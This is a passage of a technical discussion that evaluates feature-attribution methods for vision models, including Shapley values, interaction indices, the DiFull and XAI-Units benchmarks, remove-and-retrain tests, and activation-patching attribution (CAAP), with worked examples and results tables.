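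Shapley values don't necessarily fix the ranking of patches either. Suppose a fish covers 60 patches, any one of which is enough to add 0.9 to the output, and a watermark in a single patch adds 0.1. Leave-one-out gives each fish patch 0 and the watermark 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.015 for each fish patch and still 0.1 for the watermark. The fish patches now add up to the correct total of 0.9, but the watermark is still by far the brightest patch on the heat map.

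A more general objection is that Shapley values don't determine how much the output falls when a token is removed. Two tokens each get a Shapley value of 1/2 whether the model computes their OR, computes their AND, or adds half a point for each. Removing one token when both are present lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively, so leave-one-out distinguishes the three models.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For reasonably rich classes of models, such scores can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near the input. For example,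 the functions x and 4x − 3x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method with a zero baseline gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet at x = 1 a slight increase in x raises the first function and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it, which amounts to an argument for ablation when the question is about removal.

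Interaction indices keep more of the information by scoring groups of tokens as well as single ones. The Shapley interaction index of tokens i and j averages

f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

over sets S of the other tokens, with the same kind of weighting as the Shapley value. In terms of the subset expansion, it is Σ m(T)/(|T| − 1) over all T that contain both tokens. It gives −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 for the additive model, so it separates the three cases that the single scores confuse.

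Averaging can still hide an interaction. When the output requires any two of three tokens, tokens 1 and 2 are both required if the third is absent (+1), but either is enough if it is present (−1), so their index averages to 0. The other two pairs also have an index of 0, and only the index for all three tokens, which is −2, reveals the interaction. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 triples. A reference that includes all their indices is nearly the whole function f(S), which nobody can compute or draw as a heat map.

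### Models with a planted answer

Another approach is to build a model whose correct attributions are at least partly known. Rao and colleagues do this with DiFull ("fully disconnected"). They arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, pass each through the network's convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classification head. The score for the class in the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three. They then measure the share of an attribution map's positive relevance that falls inside the correct photograph. A map with the same positive relevance everywhere gets 0.25.

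The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one. If a method highlights both, it is detecting pictures of that class rather than what the network used. Grad-CAM fails in this way because it averages gradients over the whole grid. RISE also makes errors because its random masks often hide parts of several photographs at once, which spreads the credit among them.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers small squares of the image, all do nearly perfectly on DiFull at the input layer, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero and covering that pixel changes nothing. Leave-one-out would pass for the same reason, whatever replacement value it used. DiFull therefore has no removal artefacts or interactions between photographs that could make ablation fail. It also can't show which scores are right inside the correct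 photograph, where gradient maps and ablation maps disagree.

In an ordinary grid test, where one network sees all four photographs, integrated gradients did badly at the input layer. For the VGG11 network, blurring its maps with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, made them better than Grad-CAM's. In DiFull, blurring made the maps slightly worse because it spread relevance across the borders between photographs. It isn't obvious which result to trust, since the network in the ordinary grid may use a second dog in the opposite corner as evidence.

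Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. One could build the same test for a vision transformer by giving each photograph its own class token and blocking attention between photographs. But this would remove attention between distant patches, which is a large part of what makes ablation hard to interpret in a transformer.

For the *XAI-Units* benchmark, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair synthetic data with small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. They set the networks' weights by hand, so there is no risk that training produced a model that ignores the planted feature.

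Ablation can fail some of these tests. In one, a feature matters because its value is zero, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Leave-one-out with a zero replacement doesn't change the input, so it gives the feature a score of 0, as does gradient times input. In another, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Leave-one-out correctly gives those features a score of 0 if it measures the change in probability, but not if it measures the change in the logit.

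Interactions are a bigger problem for any planted answer. In one of the XAI-Units models, the weight of a continuous feature depends on a second feature that acts as a switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 2 with the switch off and 5 with it on, the feature has the value 3, and the switch is on, so the output is 15. If removing an input means setting it to zero, leave-one-out gives 15 to the feature and 9 to the switch, while the Shapley values are 10.5 and 4.5. It might also be reasonable to give the feature all 15 and treat the switch as a condition. These answers differ even though the model's formula is known. Listing one of them as correct therefore means choosing a convention, and the benchmark will favour methods that share it.

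Lee and colleagues supply correct scores for the switch, AND and OR, but not for arbitrary logical formulas. For those, the benchmark defaults to infidelity, a test closely related to ablation. It compares the scores with how the output changes when the input is perturbed.

Success on a planted test is weak evidence that a method works on a trained transformer. A method may handle one switch and two inputs correctly but fail when 196 patches interact over twelve layers, and no one has a formula for a trained model that would reveal the failure. XAI-Units does include image tests that suit trained models, with shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. Their reference is an outline of the object, however, and a trained model may be using the background instead. Failure is more informative, because a method that gets a two-input function wrong is hard to defend. Lee and colleagues' tests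 did expose a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of its methods.

### Retraining after removal

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the problem that altered images are unfamiliar to the network. A researcher computes an attribution map for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked features, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. The new network is trained on images with gaps, so any drop in accuracy shouldn't come from unfamiliarity with them. If accuracy falls sharply, the maps presumably identified the important features.

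Surprisingly, many popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). They argue that much of the fault lies with the test rather than the methods.

One reason is that the retrained network can learn from evidence the original ignored. Suppose the original network recognises goldfish only by a watermark, and a correct map highlights the watermark. A new network trained without the watermark learns to recognise the fish themselves and is as accurate as before, so ROAR would count the correct map as a failure.

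Cai and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious reason, which they call the sign issue. Removing features from the highest score down leaves those with negative scores until last, but a negative score doesn't mean that a patch is uninformative. For example, a classifier might have logits of 2 for "kite" (the bird) and 0 for "eagle" without a certain wing patch, and 3 for both with it. The patch raises the logit for "kite" but lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.50, so its score for that probability is negative. The patch still shows a bird's wing, and a retrained network can easily learn to use it when most other evidence is gone from the dataset.

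They propose several changes. They rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, then keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. To save time, they fine-tune the model instead of fully retraining it. The fastest version adjusts only the final classification layer, using a tenth of the training images, and they estimate that it is 100 times faster than retraining.

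With 90% of the features removed, all three gradient methods they tried on small datasets did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept the top-ranked features instead, integrated gradients did best throughout. For ImageNet, they measured the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the top-ranked features, adjusting only the final layer and averaging over different amounts of removal (higher is better):

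| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients nearly failed on Swin-T, the only transformer in the study. Cai and colleagues suggest that its straight path may cancel interactions. They give the example (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), where integrated gradients gives both features zero. Leave-one-out gives each feature −1, since removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues expect that averaging over several paths would help, and the noisy version did much better. In their example, though, averaging over the two orders in which the features could be added still gives zero for both.

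The argument for the new tests is partly circular. On the small datasets, Cai and colleagues prefer these tests to ROAR because they rank integrated gradients first, as its theory predicts. When integrated gradients later fails on Swin-T, they attribute the failure to the method, not the test. The tests also remove features by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. Ju and colleagues found such an advantage when a test used the same kind of removal as the method.

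Retraining addresses missingness bias but makes redundancy a bigger problem, because the retrained network can learn to use a duplicate of the evidence that the original network may not have used. Keeping the top-ranked features doesn't help with the watermark, because a map that wrongly highlighted the fish would preserve accuracy just as well as the correct map. Freezing the hidden layers during retraining limits how much the network can change, but leaves those layers untrained on inputs with gaps.

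The outline of the gaps can also leak information. Covert and colleagues suspected this when several other methods beat ViT Shapley after retraining. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest when few patches were removed.

Testing leave-one-out with ROAR is also difficult on a large dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so computing the maps alone would take some 250 million model runs.

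### Moving activations into a blank image

Activation patching takes the vectors that a network computed for some tokens in one run and puts them into another run. Researchers have mostly used it to find out which parts of a language model do a particular job. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn it into an attribution method for vision transformers, CAAP. It works as follows:

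1. Run the model on the photograph and store the vectors of all tokens at every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank white image.
3. Choose a patch. Over the first two thirds of the layers, replace the blank image's vectors with those from the photograph at that patch and its eight neighbours.
4. Recompute the class token as it reads from this mixture. After the last replaced layer, let the nine patch tokens continue through the network too.
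5. Record the class probability as the patch's score.
6. Repeat for every patch.

The method can compute the whole map in one pass, rather than one run per patch, by giving each patch its own class token that attends only to the corresponding mixture.

CAAP inserts evidence instead of deleting it. Izadi and colleagues justify this by arguing that deleting one patch at a time underrates similar patches, because they are redundant. When a patch is inserted, similar patches don't mask its effect. In the example with the fish and the watermark, inserting any fish patch would add 0.9 and inserting the watermark would add 0.1, so the fish would be the brightest part of the map. However, the scores would no longer add up, because 60 fish patches at 0.9 each come to 54.

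Inserting pixels into a blank image has the opposite weakness, in that it misses patches the model needs together. CAAP may partly avoid this because its vectors come from a run on the complete photograph, where the token for a fish's head may already contain information about the tail.

The same property makes the scores harder to interpret, because the heat map credits a token's own patch with whatever the token has gathered from elsewhere in the image. This problem is most extreme for high-norm tokens, which can form before two thirds of the depth, where Izadi and colleagues stop because later layers mix in more of the background. CAAP's highest-scoring point fell on the object in 73% of images for ViT-L/16, a larger version of ViT-B/16, and in 83% for DeiT3-L/16. It did so in 41% for DINOv2-L, which is known to have high-norm tokens, and in 57% for the smaller DINOv2-B, in which Baxevanakis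 and colleagues found none. High-norm tokens may explain DINOv2-L's lower figure, but Izadi and colleagues didn't test this, and both DINOv2 figures have a margin of error of about four points.

On 500 ImageNet images, CAAP had the best combined score on ViT-L/16. It scored 30.75, the area under its insertion curve (73.42) minus the area under its deletion curve (42.67). The next best method, ViT-CX, scored 22.79. These figures are from the revised version of May 2026. On DeiT3-L/16, however, the corrected gradient method of Mehri and colleagues scored 35.77 and CAAP 33.28. RISE also beat CAAP on a set of especially difficult images, 23.13 to 20.33.

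Izadi and colleagues also compared CAAP with deleting or inserting the same 3 × 3 blocks as pixels. This is the most useful comparison for judging ablation, because it separates the effect of inserting from the effect of using internal activations. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Score obtained by | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
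| Deleting the block's pixels | 10.86 | 11.98 | 20.36 | 18.79 |
| Inserting the block's pixels | 13.88 | 31.47 | 29.62 | 31.17 |
| Inserting its activations (CAAP) | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |

The middle row is the difference between the published areas. The paper gives smaller differences for that row (10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16), which don't match its own columns, so either the areas or the differences contain an error. If the areas are right, most of CAAP's lead over deletion on three of the four models comes from inserting instead of deleting, and activations add less. That would be good evidence for the redundancy argument. On ViT-L/16, most of the lead comes from activations.

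CAAP shares two of ablation's other problems. It doesn't score single patches, as Izadi and colleagues insert nine tokens because inserting only one gave the worst results. It also puts the model in an unfamiliar state, because the class token reads from nine tokens of a photograph and many blank ones. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the colour of the blank image hardly mattered.

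Izadi and colleagues support CAAP's faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves, a kind of test they criticise when discussing earlier methods. This doesn't fully contradict their criticism, because their objection about redundancy applies to removing one patch at a time, while a deletion curve removes many together and eventually reaches all the copies. But they also object to altered inputs, and the curves still replace pixels with a constant or a blur. They also chose how many layers to patch partly by which depth gave the best curves, and then used the same curves to evaluate the method.
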